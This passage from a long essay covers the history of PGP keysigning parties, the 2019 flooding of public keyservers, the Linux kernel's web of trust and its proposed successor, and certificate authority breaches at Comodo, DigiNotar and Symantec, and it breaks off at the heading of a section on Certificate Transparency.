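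A similar but unconfirmed story comes from the 2016 keysigning party at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels. An anonymous message forwarded to participants claimed that someone had shown a specimen passport with no country named on it and that only 20 people had noticed. Tilanus (2016), in *Fake passport at FOSDEM 2016 keysigning*, wrote that he had missed it and signed the key, but the rest of the story depends on the anonymous message.

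### What was a signature supposed to mean?

The Debian developers argued for years about the card partly because they disagreed about what they were checking. Srivastava wanted signatures for accountability. If someone slipped hostile code into Debian, he wanted the key to lead to a real person. He repeated in *GPG keysigning* (2009) that there was otherwise no point in signing keys. Another developer wanted a physical person they could prosecute and jail. Krafft asked how Debian would sue him if he were in Switzerland, Russia, Korea or Senegal, and nobody had given him a good answer. A passport seen for half a minute would have helped little, since the signer kept no copy of it and often no record of the address.

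Krafft thought a signature should express familiarity with a person. In his view, it mattered to Debian that everything done with a key came from the same person who had passed its admission process, whatever name was on their birth certificate. Wolf was also willing to sign the keys of people he knew only by a pseudonym. The essay *Key signing parties considered useless* requires even less, only that the key's owner can receive, decrypt and answer a message sent to the email address on the key. It adds that a thief would do better to steal an existing private key than to get a new one signed under a false name, and that passport checks do not prevent such theft.

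These views protect against different things. A commenter in LWN's *Comments on "Key signing in the pandemic era"* pointed out that meeting people in person had made it harder for one developer to hold several identities, which matters to Debian because its elections give each person one vote. A long record of good work does not prevent this, since one person can build up two such records. So although familiarity is better evidence that a key belongs to the programmer everyone knows, a passport is the better check on whether that programmer also has another identity.

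The disagreement predated Krafft's card. *Keysigning @ CFP2003* (Shostack, 2003) described one camp of PGP users who thought fake ID was so easy to get that signatures based on ID made the web of trust less trustworthy. Someone relying on a stranger's signature generally could not tell which camp the signer belonged to, and GnuPG by default counted both camps' signatures the same way.

### Fewer signatures

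Debian held traditional parties for a couple more years, with more warnings, and then changed the procedure. Krafft had suggested in 2006 that people meet in small groups, chosen to shorten distances in the web of trust, where experienced signers could teach the others. Wolf says the new arrangement gives people time to talk and recognise one another, and that not everyone needs to sign everyone else's key, although most people still ask for ID. Debian's *Keysigning @ DebConf13* announced a discussion session before the signing at the 2013 conference, which Krafft would arrange. By 2016, according to *Keysigning @ DebConf16*, the plan was a discussion that might lead to several small-group signings.

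The practice has survived in this form. Before the 2025 conference, Wolf offered participants personalised maps to help them decide whom to meet (*get your personalized map of debconf25 in brest*, 2025). Participants still had a common list with a hash to compute, and could pick up printed sheets at the front desk. But Debian never settled what a signature means. Its general guidance, *Keysigning*, requires the owner of a key to convince the signer of their identity, and lets the signer decide what evidence is good enough.

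Slower checking covers fewer pairs of people in the same time. If 200 people each spend ten minutes with ten others, they need less than two hours, about as long as the party in Helsinki, and they have a fair chance of remembering whom they met. But they check 1,000 pairs instead of 19,900.

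## Why did the public keyservers fail, and where does a web of trust survive?

A signature made after a keysigning party is useful to strangers only if they can get a copy of it. They usually got it from the public keyservers, most of which ran SKS (Synchronizing Key Server) software and shared one large collection of keys. In June 2019, attackers made some of the best-known keys in that collection unusable, and the repairs stopped most PGP users from receiving other people's signatures. A smaller web of trust survives among the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, who keep their keys in a separate collection that one person maintains.

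### A database that only grew

Anyone could upload a key to an SKS server, and anyone could add a signature to somebody else's key without asking the owner. The servers did not check whether signatures were genuine. They regularly compared their collections, and each copied whatever it was missing from the others. No one could delete anything.

This made some sense in the 1990s. Introducers could publish signatures without opening an account anywhere, and no government or careless operator could remove a key or hide that its owner had revoked it. But it also meant that nobody could keep rubbish out, and the strangers' signatures that had puzzled Rose in 2000 were a mild example.

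Suppose an operator in Berlin deletes a false signature from her server. The next time her server compares its data with a server in Oslo that still has the signature, it copies the signature back. Gillmor explains in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that SKS synchronization assumes every server filters out the same things. A filter would therefore have worked only if all the volunteer operators had adopted it together.

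The same design caused trouble with European data-protection law. A PGP key usually includes its owner's name and email address, and since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right, with exceptions, to have such data erased. SKS operators could not keep it erased. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who runs the servers of kernel.org, the site that distributes the kernel, for the Linux Foundation, wrote in *Distributing kernel developer PGP keys via pgpkeys.git* (2019) that many SKS servers had shut down over the GDPR in the past year or so, and that nobody could make SKS comply. This was an administrator's opinion, not a court's, but volunteers had little reason to pay for a lawsuit to test it. Much PGP software reached the servers through a shared internet address, which its operator withdrew in June 2021, citing still more erasure requests.

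### The flooding of June 2019

The attackers uploaded huge numbers of worthless signatures to the keys of people who worked on PGP software. *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* counts 149,113 signatures on the key of Robert Hansen, who was active in the GnuPG project, and 54,616 on that of Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a Debian developer. Zimmermann's key had just over 100,000. A normal key has at most about a thousand.

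None of this made a false key look valid, since GnuPG gives strangers' signatures no weight. But GnuPG still had to load all the signatures before it could ignore them. For some lookups, the time it needed grew with the square of the number of signatures, so a key with 50,000 signatures could take 2,500 times as long as a key with 1,000.

Gillmor measured the damage on his own key. Checking his signature on one piece of software took 145 seconds of processor time, when it normally took much less than one second. In most cases GnuPG could not import his key from the keyservers, and someone who did import it might need up to an hour to delete it.

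The flooding also gave users a reason to stop checking for revoked keys. Many had set their software to fetch fresh copies of keys periodically, which would show whether an owner had revoked one. Switching this off was an obvious way to avoid a flooded key, but then users would not learn when a stolen key had been revoked.

All this had been easy to foresee. Over a year earlier, someone had put about 5,000 junk signatures on the key of Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, and a tool for this kind of abuse had been public for years. Gillmor had written a draft on how to build a keyserver that could resist it. According to Ryabitsev, the problem went unfixed because SKS had been unmaintained for more than 15 years and people considered the web of trust obsolete, since it didn't scale to the whole internet. Few people therefore saw any point in repairing the servers it depended on.

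### What the remedies removed

The keyserver keys.openpgp.org had opened shortly before the attack. It gives out keys and revocations, but it publishes a name and email address only after the owner of the address has confirmed it, and it does not pass on other people's signatures on a key. GnuPG 2.2.17 also ignored such signatures by default on keys that came from a keyserver.

Both changes stop the flooding, but they also stop the web of trust from reaching anyone new. In the earlier example, Erin's key was valid for Alice because Bob, whom Alice trusts fully, had signed it. If Alice now fetches Erin's key from keys.openpgp.org, it arrives without Bob's signature, so GnuPG has no trusted signature to count. Erin can still send Alice a copy that includes the signature, but then they are already in touch and could compare fingerprints over the phone instead.

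The public supply of signatures ended, but the web of trust is still technically possible because GnuPG still contains the trust rule and users can switch the old behaviour back on. Most people probably never noticed the change, since they had not chosen any introducers, but organised groups did. Arch Linux, a volunteer-run version of Linux, reversed GnuPG's change in its own copy because the change broke the chain of signatures the project relied on.

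A keyserver could have kept the signatures and published only those the key's owner had approved, but that would have required new software on both sides for a feature few people used. Gillmor instead advised people to get keys directly from their correspondents or look them up through the domain of the correspondent's email address. The second method lets whoever runs the domain decide which key people receive, which brings back the kind of authority PGP had tried to avoid.

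### The kernel's developers

In December 2025, the cryptographer Peter Gutmann asked on a security mailing list whether anything used the "cobweb of trust". Someone suggested Debian's collection of developers' keys, and Collin Funk added the Linux kernel.

The kernel's web of trust dates from 2011, when intruders broke into kernel.org and developers had to prove who they were before they could use it again. In *kernel.org status*, Anvin (2011) told them they would need keys cross-signed by other developers. Within days, Frank Eigler questioned on the kernel's mailing list what threat passport checks were supposed to address, much as Debian's developers had after Krafft's experiment.

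The kernel.org administrators wanted signatures because, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide*, they have assumed since 2011 that an attacker may take over any part of their servers at any time. People should therefore trust the developers and never the site that hosts the code. Kernel maintainers each look after part of the code and send batches of changes to Linus Torvalds, who decides what goes in. When a maintainer signs a batch, Torvalds can check where it came from even if an intruder controls kernel.org.

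Linux Magazine's *Zack's Kernel News* reports a case in which this check had an effect. Kees Cook, a well-known kernel security developer, sent Torvalds changes signed with an unfamiliar key. Torvalds said the changes looked fine but refused to take them because the key was not Cook's usual one and was not in kernel.org's collection. The changes really did come from Cook, so the case shows only that Torvalds checks keys, not that he has caught an impostor. By this account, he compared the key with the one he remembered and with kernel.org's list, but did not mention the chain of signatures behind it.

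That list was Ryabitsev's response to the failure of the keyservers. He had looked at the alternatives in 2019 and found that none would carry the developers' signatures on one another's keys. Nor did he want to give those signatures up, because the developers would then have to rely on kernel.org to tell them whose key was whose, and kernel.org had been hacked before. So he set up a public repository of developers' keys, which works as follows:

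- Developers email their updated keys to a kernel.org address, and Ryabitsev adds them. At the start he did this entirely by hand.
- The repository drops every signature made by a key that is not in it. To flood a key, an attacker would first need to get thousands of false developers past Ryabitsev.
- For each key, it includes a diagram of the chains of signatures leading to Torvalds.
- Anyone can download the whole collection and run a script to keep it up to date.

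Ryabitsev has considerable power under this arrangement because he can leave out a key or delay publishing a revocation, but he cannot forge a signature by Torvalds or anyone else. A developer who already has a few colleagues' keys can check the rest without trusting Ryabitsev or his server, while a customer of a certificate authority (CA) has to trust the CA.

### Old signatures

The kernel developer Uwe Kleine-König (2025), in *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1*, warned that a large and important part of the kernel community had signed one another's keys long ago, with methods that have since become unsafe. His example was SHA-1, a hash algorithm from the 1990s that GnuPG and other PGP programs no longer treat as secure.

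In 2020, the cryptographers Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin made two PGP keys with different names but the same SHA-1 hash, so a signature on one was also valid on the other. An attacker could get the harmless key signed at a key-signing party and then copy the signature to the other. The attack only works if the attacker prepares both keys before the signing. Signatures from before such attacks were practical are therefore probably sound, but programs that reject SHA-1 altogether will still discard them.

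Anyone who still has a verified copy of a colleague's key can sign it again with a newer method in a minute or so, without another meeting. But each signer would be doing this mostly for the benefit of others. People do still add some new signatures. Kleine-König advertised a keysigning session at a conference in Nice in May 2025, and asked latecomers to bring a passport, a pen and their key fingerprint on slips of paper. The session used Sassaman's method from the Debian parties.

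The web of trust works here because the group is fairly small, and many of its members work together regularly and meet at the same conferences. Members also have a reason to take part, since a maintainer with a recognised key can get changes into the kernel, and Ryabitsev does the upkeep as part of his job. The general public had none of these advantages. Even the Linux Foundation doubts that it can extend the arrangement to its hundreds of other projects. Its identity-technology branch, LF Decentralized Trust, says in a progress report, *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, that so much manual work is hard to justify for them.

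### A reputation built over two years

The foundation cites the attack on xz, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, as its main reason for wanting something better. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to a backdoor that would have let its creator run commands on affected machines. It had reached only test versions of the major Linux systems, but a few months later it would probably have been on many servers.

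One of the project's maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, planted the backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though LF Decentralized Trust thinks a state was most likely behind it. Jia Tan had contributed useful work for about two years, while other accounts, apparently also false, pressed the overworked original maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan eventually got the right to publish releases, and signed them.

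Those signatures were valid, and the attacker didn't break any cryptography, although Affinidi, a company helping to build the proposed replacement, writes that xz showed how a patient attacker "can break the cryptography". The key belonged to the person who had been maintaining xz. Laurie thought users of Apache needed to know this about a key, and Krafft thought a signature should express it. Checking for this protects users well against an impostor with a new key, but not against a maintainer who does the job honestly until they can gain from doing otherwise.

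A passport check might have helped a little against the xz backdoor. xz was not part of the kernel's web of trust, and Jia Tan never had to meet anyone. According to LF Decentralized Trust, a kernel developer needs signatures from two others to join that web, which normally means showing one's face and some form of ID. This would deter many attackers and leave witnesses, but a government can issue real passports in false names and find people to use them.

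### Relationship credentials

LF Decentralized Trust traces its project to October 2024, when Linux Foundation head Jim Zemlin asked its members for a way to prove that developers are real people with real relationships, without a central database of identities. The project is closely related to the First Person Project, which aims to let people prove online that they are human without giving up their privacy.

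Two people who know each other exchange verifiable relationship credentials instead of signing each other's public keys. Each credential is a signed statement that the relationship exists, and the holder keeps it in an app instead of publishing it. The credentials refer to decentralized identifiers (DIDs). A DID stays the same when its keys change, and a person can use a different DID for each relationship. A group such as the kernel project can then become a "verifiable trust community" and issue membership credentials, which a kernel developer could show to another project where nobody knows them. If the group makes sure that each person gets only one membership credential, the credential can also serve as proof that the holder is a unique human being. OpenVTC is the software meant to let an open-source project set up such a community easily.

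Some of this would fix faults in PGP. Strangers could not flood a credential with signatures if it sits on its owner's phone. Outsiders could no longer study who has met whom, as they can with the kernel's public signatures. People could replace an old key without collecting every signature again, so a problem like the one with SHA-1 should be easier to deal with.

LF Decentralized Trust also concedes that the biggest difference in scaling comes from including communities as well as individuals in the system, so it expects strangers to rely mostly on institutions that decide who is a member. That is probably right, given how poorly individual vouching scaled. But each institution will need somebody to do Ryabitsev's job, and a project that trusts another's membership credentials will depend on how carefully the other admits people.

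The software cannot do the judging either. At an event in February 2026, about 200 people tried an app for exchanging relationship credentials and made over 650 connections in a day, or about six or seven each. This shows that the app is quick and that people will use it at a conference. It doesn't show whether they knew whom they were connecting with, and in Helsinki speed ruined the checking.

In the xz attack, Jia Tan was pleasant and competent, and could have collected genuine credentials from colleagues. Proof that each account belonged to a different human would have made the supporting accounts harder to fake. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) also mentions North Koreans who get work as developers under false identities. Proving that they are human would not expose them, because they are real people.

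### No decision from Prague

Kernel developers had mixed feelings about the plan. In late 2025, Foxboron, a developer who wanted the Linux community to move away from PGP, asked online for workable ways to replace it. Ryabitsev said that an established web of trust is hard to replace for the same reason that people stay on Facebook. Foxboron agreed, but thought a centrally signed bundle of keys might be enough in some cases. Ryabitsev then said that a successor was coming, and hoped that by mid-2026 it would give the kernel a way to stop relying on PGP.

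Another participant objected that nobody needed a "web3-like cryptographic-identity system" when a signed list of maintainers and their keys would do. The same person said many maintainers had kept their keys for over ten years because people treat a key as an identity. That second complaint is an argument for DIDs. The first is harder to answer, since Torvalds seems to have used Ryabitsev's repository as such a list. But a centrally signed list would bring back the single point of attack that the developers have tried to avoid since 2011.

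When Leemhuis, who tracks bugs for the kernel, posted extracts from the foundation's progress report, one reply asked whether the new system was just PGP's web of trust, "like a 30 year old thing". Leemhuis said that it was supposed to solve the web of trust's problems with scale, but that he had not cared enough to check.

The foundation's descriptions became more modest over the year. In February, the programme for LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026) described developers as already implementing the credentials to replace the kernel's web of trust. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior kernel maintainers, took part in the session. By October, when Reed and colleagues were due to speak at a developers' conference in Prague, their abstract called the system a proposal and promised a demonstration that it was ready for kernel.org to adopt. The foundation had aimed to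 have a version ready for maintainers to review at their invitation-only annual summit the next day, 8 October.

The maintainers do not appear to have published a decision. Neither the October nor the November issue of the Linux Foundation's newsletter listed an adoption among the month's main news. This is only weak evidence, because a postponement or a quiet trial would have been unlikely to appear there. But the foundation had been promoting the project for two years and would presumably have announced an adoption. In their abstract for Prague, Reed and colleagues still described the PGP web of trust as what the kernel uses today.

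## Why did certificate authorities spread, and how were they compromised?

Certificate authorities (CAs) reached the general public largely because the browser does the checking, using a list of CAs that most people have never looked at. Visitors to a website don't have to compare fingerprints, inspect a passport or choose an introducer. Almost every page people open in Chrome now loads over HTTPS, the web's encrypted protocol, which requires a certificate. But a careless or hacked CA can endanger any site, including sites that have never dealt with it. In 2011, intruders obtained false certificates for Google from two CAs.

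### How a browser checks a certificate

Suppose a visitor opens bank.example. Before the page appears, the browser and the bank's server go through roughly these steps:

1. The server sends its certificate, which binds the name bank.example to a public key. It usually also sends an intermediate certificate, which belongs to the part of the CA that issued the first one.
2. The browser checks that the name on the bank's certificate matches the address and that the certificate has not expired.
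3. It uses the public key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the bank's certificate.
4. It looks for whoever signed the intermediate certificate and finds a root certificate that is already on its own list. It checks the signature with the root's public key, and the chain ends there.
5. The server signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, and the browser checks this signature against the bank's certificate. Anyone can copy the certificate, but only the holder of the private key can pass this step.

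A CA signs its own root certificate, so the signature doesn't show that the CA is trustworthy. A browser accepts the root because the browser's maker put it on its list of trusted roots. Intermediate certificates let the CA keep the root's private key offline. If an intermediate's key is stolen, browser makers can block that intermediate without cutting off customers who rely on the CA's other intermediates.

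Very few organisations draw up these lists. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) traced the lists used by 77% of the 200 most common browsers and other programs in a sample of web traffic. Nearly all the lists came from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Google has since started its own list for Chrome, and its decisions can force site owners to act. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, December 2026) announced that Chrome would stop accepting one common type of CA key the following March. Sites that depend on such a key will need new certificates, or visitors will see a full-page warning.

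### Free certificates and browser warnings

Before 2015, website owners typically had to buy a certificate, answer an email to prove that they controlled the domain, install the certificate by hand, and remember to renew it. In September 2015, Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority run by the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, began issuing free certificates and automated the whole procedure with a protocol called ACME.

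With ACME, software on the server requests a certificate for a site such as bakery.example. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, which the software places at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches that address over the internet. If it finds the right code, the applicant evidently controls the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. The software installs the certificate and repeats the procedure before the certificate expires. All of this can happen without the baker's knowledge and without Let's Encrypt learning who the baker is.

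Like a newcomer to PGP, a new CA has a key that nobody's software recognises. IdenTrust, an established CA, solved this for Let's Encrypt by signing its key, so browsers that already accepted IdenTrust accepted Let's Encrypt too. That one signature was enough for Let's Encrypt to reach most of the web, and ISRG's *10 years* (2025) acknowledges that ISRG could not have launched the service without it.

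ISRG reports that Let's Encrypt now often issues ten million certificates a day. Its annual report (ISRG, 2025) counts 762 million websites using them, up from 492 million a year earlier. The worldwide share of Firefox page loads over HTTPS rose from below 30% to about 80% in roughly five years and has stayed there, while the share in the United States is close to 95%. The annual report measures the worldwide rise from a higher starting point, 39%. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share in Chrome rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by about 2020, depending on the operating system.

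Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to private addresses, such as the one for a home router's settings page. CAs can't certify an address like 192.168.0.1 because millions of devices on different networks use it and nobody owns it. Excluding private sites raises the encrypted share of traffic in Chrome on Windows from 95% to 98%.

Let's Encrypt caused only part of the rise, and ISRG doesn't claim otherwise. In the same years, Chrome began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure". Chrome now goes further and, by default, asks all users for permission before it makes an unencrypted connection, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in October 2026 in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. Free certificates probably mattered most to small sites, and warnings to companies that could already afford a certificate, but we can't separate the two effects using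 the overall figures. Let's Encrypt was still clearly important. By March 2019 it had issued about two thirds of all unexpired certificates, according to figures reproduced in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)* by Serrano, Hadan and Camp.

### The weakest issuer

Step 4 accepts any root on the list, so the bank depends on every CA there, not only its own. A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk adds up.

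If each of *n* CAs has a probability *p* of a serious compromise in a given year, and the compromises are independent, the probability that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 100 CAs each have a 0.5% chance of a serious compromise in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%, even though each CA would have a serious compromise only once in 200 years on average. If a bank chose a CA that could never fail, the figure would fall only from 39.4% to 39.1%, because the other 99 could still be compromised.

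These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows *p* and it certainly differs from one CA to another. Mozilla's list had 57 participating CAs in early 2019, which would give about 25% instead of 39%. It is also doubtful that compromises are independent, because CAs use similar software and the same intruder can attack several of them. If compromises cluster, more years will pass without any, but more CAs will be compromised in the years when they do occur.

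*Certified Lies* (2012) points out that a government can also compel any CA in its country to issue a false certificate for any website, and browsers everywhere will accept it without a warning. A site's users are therefore vulnerable to many governments as well as many companies.

### Comodo's partner

Comodo, a large CA, let some of its business partners check applicants on its behalf. On 15 March 2011, an intruder got into one partner's account, created a new user name on it, and ordered nine certificates within two hours. Eight were for login pages and other addresses at Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla, and the ninth was for the name "global trustee".

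Comodo's system issued the certificates that a trusted partner ordered, so the intruder didn't need to break into Comodo's own servers or steal its keys. Neither happened, according to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011). eWeek reported that 9% of Comodo's partners could order certificates using their own checks on who controlled a domain rather than Comodo's.

Comodo had a warning before the 2011 attack. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* records that in 2008 a researcher, Eddy Nigg, found a Comodo reseller that did no domain checks and obtained a certificate for mozilla.com from it. After the 2011 attack, Comodo stopped relying on resellers for these checks.

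The damage from the 2011 Comodo breach was probably small. Comodo noticed almost immediately and revoked all nine certificates. It could confirm that the intruder had received only one of them, for Yahoo's login page. When someone in Iran tested that certificate, Comodo's server already reported it as revoked.

Comodo concluded that a state was likely behind the attack. Most of the activity came from Iran, the targets were communication services rather than banks, and the certificates were useful only to someone who could redirect other people's traffic. These are good reasons to suspect a state, but they aren't proof, because a lone hacker could have chosen the same targets and hoped to give the certificates to someone who controlled a network.

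The response was less impressive than the detection. Comodo told Mozilla the next evening. Rejecting all Comodo certificates in Firefox would have broken a significant part of the web, and a narrower block was difficult because Comodo had issued the false certificates directly from a root, without an intermediate. Mozilla therefore wrote their serial numbers into Firefox's code and released the update on 22 March. It kept the breach quiet until then, partly because it feared the attackers would block the update. Mozilla (2011) later called this silence the wrong decision, since users could have protected themselves sooner. Meanwhile, an outside researcher, Jacob Appelbaum, had worked out from public data that something had gone wrong at a CA (University of Washington, *Detecting Certificate Authority Compromises and Web Browser Collusion*, 2011).

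### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA founded in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It also issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services. The security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in there, and its final report, *Black Tulip* by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), together with an earlier interim report, gives the following sequence:

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
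| 17 June | An intruder gets into DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the network that holds the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first false certificates, including one for Google |
| 19 July | DigiNotar's staff discover false certificates and begin revoking them |
| 28 July | Staff find that someone in Iran has checked the status of a false certificate |
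| 4 August | Use of the false Google certificate rises sharply |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google help forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

The intruder got in through a known flaw in outdated web software, moved on to the office network, and from there tunneled to the CA servers, which had no direct connection to the internet. Those servers stood in a highly secure room shielded against electronic eavesdropping, but they all belonged to a single Windows domain, so one user name and password gave access to all of them. Prins (2011) adds in the interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"*, that the password was weak and the servers had no antivirus software.

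The keys were in a separate hardware device that staff had to activate with a smartcard. This should have stopped an intruder who controlled only the servers. But some servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which required an active key. Staff had apparently left keys switched on for this job, and the intruder could have used the same keys.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, including some for Google, Facebook, Skype, the CIA, the Persian-language website Balatarin, and the Tor Project, whose software helps people avoid surveillance. The intruder had deleted or altered records on the CA servers, so there may have been more false certificates.

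DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, when staff repaired a daily automated test that had stopped working. The test compared issued certificates with the company's office records. DigiNotar revoked the certificates it could find, hired a security firm, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem. It did not tell the public about the break-in for almost six weeks.

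DigiNotar had missed the false Google certificate because its serial number was not in the company's records. DigiNotar also ran a server that browsers could use to check whether a certificate was still valid. Under the standard rules, the server returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise, so an Iranian user's browser could check the false certificate and get that response. Fox-IT had the server changed on 1 September so that it rejected every certificate missing from the records.

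Those requests to DigiNotar's server are the main evidence of who was exposed. They came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT sampled the other addresses and found that most belonged to services that hide a user's location, so people in Iran may have been behind many of those too. The number of people exposed is uncertain because a whole office may share one address, one person may use several, and some older browsers never sent such requests.

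The attackers probably fed false entries to the servers that translate domain names into internet addresses. Someone who typed Gmail's address would then reach the attackers' server, and most browsers would show no warning because the certificate was valid. The attackers could read the person's email and steal a password or a login cookie, which might keep working after the attack ended. Prins warned that they could also use the email account to reset the person's passwords on Facebook and Twitter.

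Chrome caught the false certificate only because Google had given it a list of the keys to expect for Google's own sites. Chrome had no such list for most other sites, so the discovery depended on the attackers targeting Google and on one user reporting the warning.

DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, had claimed that the breach would have little material effect on its business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar ceased to exist within weeks, but the cleanup took time because Dutch lawyers, notaries and ministries relied on its certificates. Its government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and most of the remaining public ones not until 1 November.

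Fox-IT also traced several connections to Iran and found that one of the intruder's scripts contained a phrase seen after the Comodo attack. This suggests that the same person or group was involved in both attacks. It doesn't show who ordered them, though intercepting so many people's traffic would have been hard without access to Iranian networks.

### Symantec

Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because few people outside the Netherlands would notice. Symantec was much harder to remove because millions of websites used its certificates.

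Symantec's problem was poor practice, not a break-in. SSLMate, which sells certificate monitoring, reports that over several years Symantec had issued more than 100 test certificates for 76 domains without asking their owners. Google found out in 2015 while monitoring Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of issued certificates, where it saw a test certificate for google.com. Google continued to trust Symantec but required it to log all its certificates from then on, so that others could watch what it issued.

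In 2017, Andrew Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, found more than 100 other certificates that Symantec had issued without proper checks. The investigation that followed also found that Symantec was still letting outside companies check who controlled a domain, six years after the attack on Comodo's partner.

This time Google decided to withdraw its trust, but gradually. The decision affected millions of websites, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Browser Distrust*. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another CA. Mozilla had to write special rules into its software to keep trusting some intermediates that other organisations ran independently under Symantec's roots. Ma and colleagues found that Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux that copy Mozilla's list, could not copy these rules because their lists allowed only full trust or none. Both ended up trusting some of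 the Symantec roots again.

Browsers removed Symantec despite its size, but its size led them to do so gradually, over two years. A sudden removal would also have been hard to justify, because millions of harmless sites would have displayed warnings and visitors would have learned to click through them. I know of no evidence that anyone used Symantec's improper certificates to attack users, whereas attackers were already using the false Google certificate from DigiNotar.

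### Who pays for the checking?

A CA's checks mainly protect visitors, but site owners choose the CA and pay for the certificate. Serrano and colleagues describe this as a moral hazard, meaning that the party deciding how much risk to take does not bear the harm. PGP had a similar problem, because users who carefully checked someone's passport before signing their key were mostly helping strangers.

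Competition does little to correct this. A careful CA is likely to be slower and more expensive, yet browsers treat its certificates like any other CA's. Choosing it also hardly makes a site safer. Visitors have the most to lose but no say in which CA a site uses. Let's Encrypt charges nothing, so it doesn't lose a sale when it refuses an applicant, but this removes the conflict of interest only for its own certificates.

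The main pressure in the other direction is the threat that browsers will stop trusting a CA, which can destroy its business. The threat is less credible for a large CA.

Serrano and colleagues looked for the effects of these incentives in more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Bugzilla, Mozilla's public bug tracker. They kept 379 incidents up to early 2019 in which a CA or a related company was clearly at fault, and classified each by type and cause. Software bugs caused 24% of the incidents, and misunderstanding or not knowing the rules caused 18%. The researchers attributed another 14% to business decisions or testing. Examples include backdating certificates to get around a ban on an old algorithm, and charging customers to revoke certificates after a well-known security flaw had exposed their keys.

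That 14% supports the argument about incentives, but it relies on outsiders' judgements of why companies acted as they did. The true share could be higher, since a CA that broke a rule on purpose can claim to have misunderstood it. Even so, deliberate rule-breaking was less common than bugs and confusion, which better incentives would only partly fix.

Most of the incidents were also far less serious than DigiNotar's. The largest group, 39%, involved certificates with incorrect or badly formatted fields. Only 33 of the 379 incidents involved false certificates that a CA had issued or might have issued. Of these, 15 came from inadequate checks on the applicant, nine from software bugs, and five from poor security. An attacker could therefore more often get a false certificate by applying for one than by hacking the CA, though hacking gets the most attention.

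### Who finds the mistakes?

CAs reported only 67 of the 379 incidents (18%) themselves. The share was rising, from 8% in 2017 to 31% in 2018, as public logs and automatic checking tools made mistakes harder to hide. These tools probably also explain much of the jump in recorded incidents, from 45 in 2016 to 135 in 2017. Because the counts depend partly on how easily mistakes are detected, a CA with many recorded incidents isn't necessarily a bad one. DigiCert had the most, with 60, but it was also one of the largest CAs and reported 22 of those incidents itself. A later study from the same university, by Abbott, Blasio and colleagues (2025), extended the collection to the end of 2021 and drew on 597 Bugzilla reports.

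The WebPKI Observatory, a public dashboard, combines 1,690 Bugzilla incidents from between 2014 and 2025 with data on certificates and browser lists. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, the organisations that run the browser lists found 52% of the incidents, automated outside tools found 14%, and CAs themselves found only 9%. It doesn't attribute the other 25%. The Observatory's creator is building a business that sells compliance software (Unmitigated Risk, *When Compliance Records Become the Only Honest Signal*), and so has an interest in showing that CAs monitor themselves badly.

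The 9% probably understates how well CAs check their own work. When a CA catches a faulty certificate before issuing it, there is usually no incident to report, so these catches are mostly missing from Bugzilla. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 18% in the earlier study, because one measures who found problems and the other measures who reported them. But in both counts, outsiders bring most of the known problems to light, even though CAs have far better access to their own systems.

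Governance failures, such as missing a disclosure deadline or breaking the CA's own written policy, grew from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. They are less alarming than a false certificate for Google, but they often precede more serious problems. In 10 of the 16 cases where browsers stopped trusting a CA, the CA already had a documented pattern of incidents, and the median time from the first incident to removal was 3.2 years.

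Few people are watching for such patterns. In 2025, Chrome staff helped discuss 18% of the incidents and Mozilla staff 8%. In 2017, when there were about half as many incidents, Mozilla staff helped discuss 79%. Microsoft's list accepts 346 roots, more than any other, but the Observatory has no record of Microsoft commenting on any of the 1,690 incidents.

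## What repaired the certificate system?

Any CA on a browser's list can still issue a certificate for any website. Site owners can publish a record naming the CAs they allow, and since 2017 CAs have had to check it, but a hacked or careless CA may not. The repairs that followed DigiNotar's collapse are mostly designed on the assumption that false certificates will still exist. They make such certificates easier to find, shorten the time they stay usable, and penalize CAs that keep breaking the rules.

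### How Certificate Transparency works

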